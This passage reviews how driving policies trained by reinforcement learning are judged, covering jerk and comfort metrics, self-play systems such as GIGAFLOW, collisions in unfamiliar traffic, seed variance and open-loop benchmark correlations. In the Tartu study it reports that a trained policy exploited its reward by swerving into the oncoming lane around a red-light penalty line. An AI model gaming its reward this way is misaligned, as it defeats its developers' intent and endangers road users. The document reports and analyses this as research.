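Jerky control persists partly because researchers usually judge policies by their return. Chen and colleagues point out that this may be enough for games, but it leaves out wear on a physical machine and the safety of the people in it. If weaving does not lower the reward, training does not discourage it.

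Some algorithms also encourage randomness. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's choices are, so that the policy keeps exploring. SAC pushes the probability of each action towards a value proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected return after that action, including the bonus, and α is the weight of the bonus. If a policy chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.01, and α = 0.1, the better action gets a probability of only 52.5%, and a policy that draws afresh at every step switches actions on about half of all steps. Engineers can turn off the random draws after training and always take the better action, but a little sensor noise can still reverse the order of two almost equal estimates and make the policy switch. Chen and colleagues describe a policy for the video game Pong that plays well without any random draws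 but shakes its bat up and down for no reason.

A coarse set of actions can make smooth driving impossible. In *Reinforcement learning for safety-critical control of an automated vehicle*, Thaler, Rammerstorfer and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a policy for a mobile test robot and evaluated it in simulation. The policy chooses among 121 combinations of 11 accelerations and 11 steering angles. In the published formula, the steering angles are about 5.5 degrees apart, and the two nearest to straight ahead are 2.7 degrees to the left and right. Because zero is not an option, the policy has to alternate between these two angles to hold a straight line. On a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase at 5 m/s, each switch would change the lateral acceleration by 0.85 m/s². If the wheels took a tenth of a second to move from one angle to the other, the jerk would be 8.5 m/s³, just over nuPlan's limit. The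 reward has no term for smoothness, and Thaler and colleagues suggest that changing the reward could make the driving smoother.

A policy with continuous steering can still drive jerkily, because the best policy for a given reward may use only the extremes of the steering range. Suppose a car is 0.5 m to the side of its line, travelling parallel to it, and can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s². The quickest way back, known as bang-bang control, is to accelerate as hard as possible towards the line for half the time and away from it for the other half, which takes 2√(0.5/4) = 0.71 seconds. Spreading the same manoeuvre over 3 seconds needs only 0.22 m/s². A reward for lane position favours the quicker manoeuvre, since the car spends fewer steps off its line. If the policy responds to every small error in the same way, the car never settles on its line.

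### Penalties and policy inertia

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.05 per switch with three algorithms in a simple highway simulator. On a two-way road where the car has to overtake, the switching share fell with all three. At an intersection, where rewards are rare, the penalty backfired. They suspect that it distorted the original reward and that the policies learned some unintended behavior.

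Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which Mysore and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the reward alone and adds two penalties to the training objective:

maximise J(π) − λ₁ × |π(s′) − π(s)| − λ₂ × |π(s + noise) − π(s)|.

As before, J(π) is the expected return, and s and s′ are successive situations. The first penalty discourages sudden changes of command from one step to the next. The second discourages different commands in nearly identical situations. Mysore and colleagues tried the method on a quadrotor drone, so their results do not show how it affects collisions in traffic. The penalties could discourage necessary braking, because a pedestrian's first step off the kerb changes the scene very little but should change the braking command a great deal. Chen and colleagues also criticise an earlier regulariser of this general kind because a policy can respond smoothly to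 its inputs and still produce an uneven sequence of actions.

The paper's own method, policy inertia, acts directly on the sequence of actions. A second network takes the situation and the previous action as input and outputs a weight μ between 0 and 1. With probability μ the car repeats its previous action; otherwise it draws a new one from the ordinary policy. If the ordinary policy would change action on half of all steps and μ is 0.8, the combined policy changes action on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of them. Training adjusts μ to raise the return and does not penalise switching as such.

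Chen and colleagues tested the method on four highway tasks and four Atari games, with five training runs each. The switching share fell substantially, especially compared with SAC, while the return stayed about the same. The reduction was larger when they doubled the number of vehicles on the two-way road. They also proved that some value of μ always makes the policy at least as smooth without lowering its return, but μ = 0, which changes nothing, already satisfies the theorem. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which compared switching and return but did not count collisions. The crash rate can change even when the return does not, as the ten-kilometre example showed.

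Inertia can also delay a necessary reaction. If μ stayed at 0.8 when a hazard appeared, a car making ten decisions a second would start to brake 0.4 seconds late on average, and at 50 km/h it would travel another 5.6 m in that time. The second network is supposed to lower μ at such moments. In one drive that Chen and colleagues examined, it kept the car straight when the ordinary policy proposed a pointless lane change, and allowed a useful one twelve steps later. When they set a high minimum for μ, the driving became even smoother but the return fell.

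### Imitation as a way of smoothing the ride

Human drivers seldom weave at 1 Hz, so imitating them should make a policy smoother. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added imitation to reinforcement learning partly for this reason. Its camera-based policy first learned to imitate human driving, then trained in street scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting, where PPO updates alternated with further imitation updates. The reward penalised collisions and large departures from the human driver's path or heading, but not jerk. Gao and colleagues tested policies trained with different proportions of the two kinds of update on 337 new scenes with dense traffic, in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

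| PPO updates : imitation updates | Collision ratio | Average distance from human path | Longitudinal jerk | Lateral jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 (imitation only) | 0.229 | 0.238 | 3.93 | 0.103 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.137 | 0.274 | 4.54 | 0.092 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.089 | 0.257 | 4.50 | 0.082 |
| 8 : 1 | 0.125 | 0.323 | 5.29 | 0.115 |
| 1 : 0 (PPO only) | 0.143 | 0.345 | 4.20 | 0.085 |

The 4:1 mixture had the fewest collisions, about 30 in the 337 scenes, against 48 with PPO alone and 77 with imitation alone. Compared with PPO alone, it also stayed closer to the human path, with 4% less lateral jerk but 7% more longitudinal jerk. Gao and colleagues take the high jerk at 8:1 as a sign that too much reinforcement learning makes driving less smooth, but PPO alone had less longitudinal jerk than any mixture. The comparison does not include return, so it cannot show whether the policy with the fewest collisions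 also had the highest return.

### Smooth driving that ends in a crash

A car that drifts steadily out of its lane has almost no jerk. If it travels at 20 m/s and points one degree away from the lane direction, it moves sideways at 0.35 m/s and uses up the 0.85 m of spare room in 2.4 seconds. Its lateral acceleration, jerk and yaw rate are zero the whole time.

Dauner and colleagues scored a planner that drives straight at constant speed. On the original set of recorded scenes, it received 100% for comfort, slightly more than the human drivers' 99.9%. They then removed the scenes in which this planner did well, leaving those that call for some steering or braking. It still received 100% for comfort, but it stayed on the drivable area in only 59.3% of the scenes, and its collision score was 68.6 out of 100. The human drivers scored 100 on both.

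Comparisons of trained policies also give little reason to treat smoothness as a sign of safety. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, ran several methods in a highway simulator, 100 times for a minute each at three traffic densities. In light traffic, a planner called SO-DM had an average jerk of 1.45 and completed 32% of its runs. A policy trained by deep Q-learning, another form of reinforcement learning, had three times as much jerk and completed 67%. The smoothest method, a PPO policy, had a jerk of 0.06 and completed 94%. It did this by following the car in front and almost never changing lanes. When Shu and colleagues trained the same design for medium traffic, it completed only 22% of its runs.

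criticality-metrics, an online catalogue of measures for dangerous traffic situations, explains part of the difficulty. Lateral jerk registers danger only once a driver reacts to it. That makes it useful for searching recordings for near misses, on the assumption that drivers do react, but unsuitable for warning a moving car. A policy that fails to notice a pedestrian produces no jerk until the impact.

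### Hard braking that prevents a crash

nuPlan's limits would forbid many emergency stops. A car at 50 km/h that keeps to them needs a second to build up to 4.05 m/s² of braking and about 30 m to stop. A car that reaches 8 m/s² within 0.2 seconds, which good tyres on a dry road allow, stops in about 13 m with a jerk of 40 m/s³. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the hard-braking car stops in time and the comfortable one hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

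NAVSIM's formula ranks a hard stop above a collision, because a collision multiplies the score by zero. In a reward that adds its terms together, a comfort penalty also determines how likely a crash must be before the policy brakes. Suppose the penalty is c points for a hard stop and C for a crash, and nothing else affects the reward. Braking then gives a higher expected reward only if the probability of a crash without it exceeds c/C. With c = 1 and C = 10, the best policy ignores any risk below 10%. Lowering c makes the car brake earlier for real hazards, but also more often when there is no hazard.

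When Gao and colleagues removed the penalty for hitting moving obstacles, the collision ratio rose from 0.089 to 0.238 and longitudinal jerk fell from 4.50 to 3.94. The full reward led to fewer collisions and more jerk than any of the five partial rewards they tried, probably because the policy braked for more conflicts. Between systems of different design, however, lower jerk can accompany fewer collisions. The finished policy had less jerk and fewer collisions than three earlier policies trained purely by imitation, one of which had a longitudinal jerk of 11.4 and a collision ratio of 0.341.

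Measures of how closely a car follows its path can also worsen when the car avoids a collision. The policy that Thaler and colleagues trained reached 94% of its waypoints on a clear course. With one obstacle in the way, the policy swerved around the obstacle without a collision but reached only 14%.

### Injuries from hard braking

Hard braking can itself hurt people. TechCrunch obtained US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records on employees who ride in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis to supervise them during tests. According to SlashGear's summary of that reporting, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026), sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that 11 of the 2025 injuries came from Transdev,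 which employs Waymo's testers, and that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. These counts come without the distance driven, so they do not give an injury rate. The accounts also do not connect the braking to any particular way of training the software.

According to Richman, one Waymo car braked so hard when it detected children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars also braked hard when the system wrongly detected something on the road, and that this was still happening in July 2026. A jerk limit would apply equally to both kinds of stop, even though the first may have saved a child's life and a stop for a false detection protects nobody.

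Unnecessary braking also endangers the traffic behind. In May 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US road safety regulator had opened an investigation into Zoox after its cars braked suddenly and two motorcycles ran into the back of them.

Jerk is most informative where the car has no reason to move suddenly. On an empty lane-keeping route, weaving points to a control fault that may get worse on a physical vehicle, as with a Volkswagen test car that wobbled under a simulation-trained policy. A steering delay of a tenth of a second matters more when the weaving is fast, because each correction lags by 36 degrees of the cycle at 1 Hz but by only 7 degrees at 0.2 Hz. In traffic, jerk can indirectly measure passenger discomfort but not the collision rate, because it does not distinguish a necessary stop from a false alarm. In a simulator, engineers can distinguish them by replaying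 each hard stop without the braking and checking whether the car would have hit anything.

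## Simulator experiments in which the traffic or the task changes

A high return shows that a policy can drive well in the simulated world it trained in. Researchers can test whether it also drives safely in other conditions by changing the other cars' behaviour, the map or the scoring rules in the simulator. Many recent experiments of this kind start with policies trained by self-play. Such policies can go hundreds of thousands of simulated kilometres between crashes when copies of themselves drive the other cars, but some crash many times more often when different software does.

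### GIGAFLOW

The best-known self-play experiment is GIGAFLOW, by researchers at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a single network over 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years, of driving. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users at a time drove on eight maps, which the simulator randomly stretched and mirrored. The network receives lane positions and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

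GIGAFLOW uses reward conditioning so that the copies of its network don't all learn to drive alike, as they would if they had the same reward. The simulator draws separate reward weights for each road user, and each copy of the network receives its own weights as extra inputs. One car may lose many points for running a red light while another loses almost none, so the network learns to stop when the weight is high and to drive on when it is low. Most of the resulting drivers are reasonable, but some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network does not receive the other cars' weights, so it has to cope with all of these drivers.

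Most simulated driving is uneventful, so the critic predicts its return almost exactly. The advantage is then close to zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from these data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard up to 80% of the data, which concentrates training on moments when an action turned out better or worse than expected.

In its own traffic, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested it without further training in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, which starts from recorded Waymo scenes. In each, it beat the best earlier planner, although that planner had been built for that benchmark. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, all of which they attributed to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged that only five were both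 the policy's fault and avoidable.

Each of these scenes covers less than 100 m, so the Waymax test amounts to at most 4,400 km of driving. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one per 900 km, compared with one incident per 3 million km in self-play. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because recorded scenes can contain more conflicts per kilometre than ordinary driving. Sisask et al. list a Waymax collision rate of 0.43% for GIGAFLOW, which is lower than the 0.61% for a replay of the human drivers' own paths.

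### OpenGigaflow and the two kinds of figure

In December 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source counterpart, described in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. Its policy trains for a trillion steps in CARLA's towns. In self-play on those maps, it drives about 680,000 km between infractions, which include collisions and departures from the road. Charraut and colleagues caution that this figure does not measure how the policy handles unfamiliar drivers or maps, and they report benchmark scores to assess that. The CARLA results below come from longest6, a set of long routes that has two versions. All scores run from 0 to 100.

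| Planner | Method | nuPlan, reactive traffic | nuPlan, replayed traffic | CARLA v1 | CARLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGigaflow | Self-play | 91.8 | 87.5 | 90 ± 4 | 61 ± 5 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | – | 92 ± 2 | – |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, tuned for nuPlan in the nuPlan columns | 93.1 | 93.9 | – | 64 ± 2 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 92.8 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 89.6 | – | – |
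| PlanTF | Imitation | 76.1 | 84.6 | – | – |
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | – | – | – | 73 |

OpenGigaflow's results are averages over three training runs. They can't be converted into kilometres per crash because the benchmark scores also depend on factors such as progress and comfort. The self-play figure is a rate, but it applies only to familiar roads where the same network drives every other vehicle.

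That second condition matters because either driver can prevent a collision. Suppose a car on its own fails to resolve one conflict in 1,000. If the other car fails equally often and independently, one conflict in 1,000,000 ends in a crash. Among cars that do not react, the same policy crashes in one conflict in 1,000. Real failures are not independent, particularly when both cars run the same network and may misjudge the same situation, but in self-play each car still encounters others that have learned to avoid it.

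The nuPlan scores fit this explanation. CaRL, PDM-Closed and the two imitation-trained planners all score higher when the other cars replay their recordings than when they react. OpenGigaflow scores 4.3 points lower with replayed cars. It may have learned to rely on other cars reacting to it, although the scores alone cannot rule out other causes.

### Collisions in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues measured this dependence directly in May 2026. They trained two self-play policies, one with a simple fixed reward and one with a complex fixed reward, for 10¹¹ steps each, or about 317 years of driving. The simple reward covers reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment, and raises the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s from 1.5 points to 4. Reaching the goal earns 1 point.

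They then let other software drive the surrounding cars. One option was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard car-following model. An IDM car stays in the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where v is its speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap it wants. With the settings used here, a car following another at a steady 10 m/s keeps about 18 m back. It brakes for the vehicle ahead but never swerves.

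The table gives results for the policy with the simple reward on 1,000 scenes with heavy interaction. A collision counts only if the policy's car caused it.

| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| The same policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART, a model trained to imitate human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

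The policy therefore caused eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among its own copies. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the rates were lower but followed the same order, from 0.3% in its own traffic to 1.4% with IDM and 9.5% with replayed drivers. At every saved stage of training, the collision rate was close to zero in the policy's own traffic and about ten times higher with IDM, and the IDM rate did not improve steadily with more training. The two rates differed even more with the complex reward.

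Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a reward-conditioned policy to drive the surrounding cars in several styles. The policy under test caused collisions in 5.9% of scenes with cautious cars and 0.9% of scenes with aggressive ones. It had probably encountered fewer hesitant cars in training, because self-play with a reward for reaching the goal tends to produce assertive drivers. When the reward-conditioned policy was itself tested, its cautious style collided slightly more often than its normal style, which the researchers attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

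Replayed cars overstate the danger somewhat, since a real driver would often have braked. But PDM-Closed caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same replayed scenes. Part of its advantage came from making less progress, as it reached its goal in just 21% of them. Per 100 arrivals, it had about 15 at-fault collisions, compared with about 33 for the self-play policy. With IDM traffic, the self-play policy had fewer, at about 5 compared with 7 for PDM-Closed. Which planner looks safer therefore depends on both the traffic and the measure.

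The hybrid planner, which uses the self-play policy only when the rules find no acceptable path, caused collisions in 0.5% of scenes with IDM traffic and reached its goal in 67%.

### Policies meant for Tartu

Changing the traffic rules exposes a different weakness. Sisask et al. want to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, and trained two networks on a map with 436 km of the city's lanes. In August 2026 they reported tests of these networks in CARLA, in Waymax, and in scenes they built on the Tartu map.

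One network, a Transformer, had learned to get past red lights by exploiting the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car that touches the line while it is red. The published reward formulas show why going around it can pay:

1. A car reaches a red light with its next waypoint on the far side. Each waypoint earns 0.25 points, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so waiting costs roughly 0.05 points per second.
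2. Driving across the line costs up to 1 point, as much as four waypoints earn.
3. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane. If that lane is empty, the car can steer into it, pass the end of the line and return to its own side without triggering the penalty.
4. A second in the wrong lane costs at most about 0.25 points under the terms for lane position and direction. Even then the detour beats any wait longer than five seconds, and lights in training could stay red for ten.

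Sisask et al. watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found this manoeuvre in about 16% of them. In the other 84%, the car had legally passed the line before the light turned red, but CARLA requires it to be fully inside the junction by then, which is not the definition of the offence the policy had learned. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red. They can't explain why GIGAFLOW had very few such violations, since they believe its traffic lights worked in much the same way.

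The researchers chose not to include a reward penalty for driving through stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from the far more common give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, no other vehicle required the car to wait. In 24% the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy also relied on other drivers to give way. In 63 scenes, two copies of it approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course. One had priority on the main road, while the other faced a stop line on a side road. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had evidently learned to negotiate with each other without using the markings, which is risky beside a human driver who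 expects to have priority. In CARLA, the car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, and it and the approaching vehicle both braked and stayed stopped.

The car turned from the wrong lane in only one of 128 scenes that required a lane change. It gave way to 85% of pedestrians already on a crossing, usually by passing behind them, but stopped for only 39% of those waiting at the kerb. Neither choosing the correct lane nor giving way to pedestrians had its own reward. Across three CARLA benchmarks, the Transformer's collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's. However, it broke traffic rules, left the road and failed to finish routes, so its driving scores were 17 to 29, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. Sisask et al. still consider its collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic, and it trained with perfect information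 about the surrounding vehicles.

### Collision speed

Benchmarks, like many reward functions, usually count collisions without regard to speed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, published in June 2026, shows how much this can hide. It compares two policies built on DrivoR, a network that plans from camera images. One learned by imitating recorded human driving. The other, the student, learned in self-play through DAgger, with corrections from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning with exact knowledge of the scene. The researchers then adapted only the student's image processing to real camera images.

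Both policies drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets. Their average scores were similar, at 35.7 for imitation and 38.5 for self-play. In the hardest group of scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the imitation-trained policy scored higher, at 32.5 against 21.6. But over the whole test its average speed at impact was 5.27 m/s, against 1.95 m/s for the self-play policy. If every crash happened at these average speeds, the imitation-trained policy's car would have about seven times as much kinetic energy at impact.

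*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* attributes the result in the difficult scenes to the imitation-trained policy's habit of driving fast. That policy sometimes outran the cars that were trying to hit it, while the self-play policy gave way to them and often got stuck. The score includes route completion, so it rewards outrunning the other cars. Average impact speed is also incomplete because it does not show how many collisions occurred. A safety comparison needs both the number of collisions and the distribution of their speeds.

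### What improves transfer

Despite these failures, driving skill learned in one simulator can still carry over to another. On nuPlan's standard set of scenes with reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 and OpenGigaflow 91.8 without having seen nuPlan's maps. The policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained with the simple reward scored 67.2, although it had trained on those maps. The other two trained for ten times as many steps, and GIGAFLOW also varied its reward weights. Part of the difference comes from the comfort score, which the simple reward ignores, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of scale from that of variety.

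The benchmark is also fairly easy. PDM-Closed scores 92.1 even though it cannot change lanes, so a score in the nineties is weak evidence that a policy can negotiate with other drivers.

Sisask et al. randomly made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy commanded, and gave the policy no information about the change. This is a form of domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics or images so that a policy tolerates differences from its training conditions. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

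Varied traffic seems to help too. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning among a mix of different traffic agents in scenes built from real driving logs. With a search over possible actions added, the policy averaged 93.57 across three sets of nuPlan scenes, each with both reactive and replayed traffic. It scored higher than a replay of the human drivers on all three sets. In the June 2026 work on camera-based driving, a simpler version of the student network scored 33.2 in HUGSIM after self-play, 30.1 when only one car in each scene learned from the teacher, and 18.6 after plain imitation.

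Another approach is to make the self-play traffic more human. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, point out that a reward for reaching a goal encourages cars to speed up unnaturally. In many simulators cars also vanish on arrival, so the traffic thins out as a scene goes on. Their method starts from a model trained on recorded human driving and adds to the reward

α × log π_ref(a|s),

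where π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the human-driving model gives to action a in situation s, and α sets the weight. An action that people rarely take therefore costs points even if it is quick and safe. A second penalty keeps the policy's whole range of choices close to the model's. The distance between recorded human paths and the closest of the simulated ones fell from 12.7 m with ordinary self-play to 4.1 m. More realistic partners should reduce the surprise of meeting human drivers, but these results measure resemblance to people, not crashes among them.

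The amount of training does not fully explain how often a policy collides. In the Tartu study, the Transformer collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes and the other network in 4.3%, even though the Transformer had trained on far less driving (57 years against 630).

### Variation between training seeds

Training starts from random network parameters, the policy tries random actions, and the simulator places cars at random. A number called the seed determines all these random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies of different quality. Roach, the older CARLA policy, scored 22 ± 14 on longest6 v2 in the results Charraut and colleagues collected.

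OpenGigaflow's score on that benchmark is 61 ± 5 over three seeds, and CaRL's is 64 ± 2. If the 5 is a standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval for OpenGigaflow's long-run average is

61 ± 4.3 × 5/√3, or roughly 49 to 73.

The factor is 4.3 instead of the usual 2 because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The data therefore cannot show which method is better. Researchers would need about 44 training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, if both methods vary by 5 points between seeds. At GIGAFLOW's pace of nearly ten days per run, the runs for both methods would take more than two years in total on one eight-processor machine.

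If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the best of three runs scores on average about 4 points above the mean. A team that publishes its best run and compares it with a rival's average can therefore report an improvement even if the two methods are identical.

Many studies train each policy only once. Distelzweig and colleagues give no error bars because repeated training would have taken too much computing time; one run took about 20 hours on eight processors. The rise from 5 to 40 collisions in 1,000 scenes is far too large to come from the choice of scenes, and a similar gap appeared with the other reward. The exact size of the rise could change with another training seed. Sisask et al. report a spread for their CARLA scores, but it comes from driving each route three times with the same trained network, so it leaves out the variation between training runs.

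Even a well-measured average over seeds is indirect evidence for safety assurance, because a car runs one trained network, and that network's crash rate may be well above the method's average.

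## Whether scores on recorded drives predict driving in closed loop

Measuring the crash rate of a single trained policy takes a great deal of closed-loop driving, so developers usually begin by scoring the policy's plans on recorded drives. This open-loop test needs no safety driver and no model of how traffic reacts, and it gives a policy the same score every time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model and that its results vary between runs. But the open-loop test is only useful if policies that score higher on recordings also drive better in closed loop.

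### How the scores work

The oldest score is displacement error. If the recorded positions are p₁ to p_T and the planned ones are q₁ to q_T, the average displacement error is

(|q₁ − p₁| + |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_T − p_T|) ÷ T.

The final displacement error is only the last of these distances. When a policy proposes several paths, some evaluators count only the one closest to the recording, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues do in *BridgeSim* (2026). Displacement error ignores what is next to the path, so a plan that drifts a metre to the left has the same error as one that drifts a metre to the right, even if there is a lorry on the right. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar make this objection in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), using a lane change as their example.

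NAVSIM instead scores what happens when the car follows its plan for four seconds through replayed traffic. The formula for the first version appeared above with the comfort limits. The second version's formula is

no collision × on the road × right direction × traffic lights obeyed × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency with the previous plan) ÷ 16.

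It also excuses the policy for breaking a rule that the human driver broke at the same moment.

The second version can add a second stage. Before the test, software renders camera views from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later. The policy plans again from these views, and results from the views closest to the end of its first plan count most. This tests whether the policy can continue from a slightly different position, but it still never receives a view that its own driving produced.

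Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark most often paired with NAVSIM, has 220 short CARLA routes with 44 kinds of interaction. Like CARLA's leaderboard, it multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle scores 60, the same as a car that stops safely after 60% of the route. A metric that predicts this score well therefore may not predict collisions.

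### Early evidence from steering errors

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks by imitation in CARLA to control only the steering, varying their depth, training data and other settings. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its success rate over 25 trips in an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the networks with the lowest errors, the correlation between squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

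Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large error in a bend, which barely affected its average.

Changing the recorded data raised the correlation between scores and closed-loop driving more than changing the error formula did. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from cameras that faced 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. These images resemble what a car sees after it has turned away from its path, so they test whether the policy can steer back. With the front camera alone, the best alternative formulas reached about 0.65. One of them, thresholded relative error, counts how often the steering is wrong by more than a tenth of the recorded angle. The network with the lowest error by this measure was the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons,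 compared with 6 of 12 for squared error.

Later work found the same weakness in displacement error. According to Wang and colleagues, Dauner and others showed in 2023 that this measure had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving, and the best open-loop entry in that year's nuPlan challenge drove poorly in closed loop. Another group matched the best open-loop results on a popular dataset with a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration.

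### The correlation studies of 2025 and 2026

Aich and colleagues repeated the 2018 analysis with harder routes, averaging 1.5 km, and 82 variants of one imitation-trained design. Thresholded relative error now correlated at 0.56 with CARLA's driving score, and the correlation for a related metric was 0.22, down from 0.65 in 2018. The earlier study used a simpler town and compared these metrics only with the success rate.

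Their metric gives more weight to errors made when the policy is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same image, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measure the variance u of its outputs. They then multiply the error by u^γ, where γ sets how much uncertainty matters, and combine several of these weighted errors. The combined metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 higher than the best earlier metric they tested. Measuring uncertainty with several separate networks raised the correlation to 0.80.

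Even a correlation of 0.69 accounts for only about half of the variation in driving scores. It may also be too high, because Aich and colleagues optimised the weights in the combination and do not report testing them on models left out of that step. Some of the 82 variants were copies deliberately weakened by switching off 10 to 30% of the network, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. In small-scale tests with robot cars, the metric did well on short set scenarios, but a plain average of the control errors predicted the driving score better on longer outdoor routes.

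Wang and colleagues obtained a much higher figure by comparing published results. For eight methods with scores on both benchmarks, the first version of NAVSIM's score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score, so the two benchmarks put the methods in nearly the same order. For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 over seven methods. The correlation calculated from their printed figures is −0.14, but with so few methods neither value differs clearly from zero.

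Of the four NAVSIM components compared, progress predicted Bench2Drive's driving score best (0.83) and the collision component predicted it worst (0.45). One reason is that the collision component barely varied, with all eight methods scoring between 97.8 and 99.5. Another is that Bench2Drive's score directly counts how much of the route the car completes, which favors progress. Multiplying just the collision, drivable-area and progress components predicted the driving score as well as the full formula did (0.90).

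With only eight methods, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the weaker methods. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. SafeDrive, which had the best collision component, was third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the version of the driving score they used measures slow driving separately.

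*BridgeSim*, by contrast, found that a NAVSIM-style score agreed well with closed-loop results on drives of four seconds, the length of a NAVSIM plan, but that the correlation fell sharply as the drives grew longer. Zhao and colleagues ran five policies trained on recorded drives in 421 scenes for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds, and compared the two scores on the same scenes. Both scores used the same rendered images, so unfamiliar graphics cannot explain the fall. With only five policies, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

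The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Zhao and colleagues tested the same trained network on recorded drives and in closed loop. The Bench2Drive comparison pairs published scores for each method, and the paper acknowledges that the training data may differ between the two benchmarks. A strong design can do well on both after separate training, even if a network trained for one would do badly on the other. It also matters whether the models being compared share a design. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as developers enlarged one family of models, but this relationship did not hold across different designs. An open-loop score may therefore be a fair guide to progress within one project but a poor way to choose between leading systems.

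### LaWanle

An overall correlation can hide how policies perform on a single manoeuvre. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), from Southeast University in China and the carmaker Chery, tested whether leading policies can make an ordinary 90-degree turn. They took 269 turns from three simulators built from real driving logs: 57 from Nvidia's AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. They scored each turn from 20 m before the junction to 5 m past it. A car fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light does not count as a failure.

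The comparison used 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. The rule for success was stricter here, requiring the plan to turn at least half as far as the driver did and to obey traffic lights. Four released policies succeeded on 86 to 95% of these samples, but the same four passed between 9 and 68% of the turns in closed loop.

| Policy | NAVSIM v2 score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
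|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
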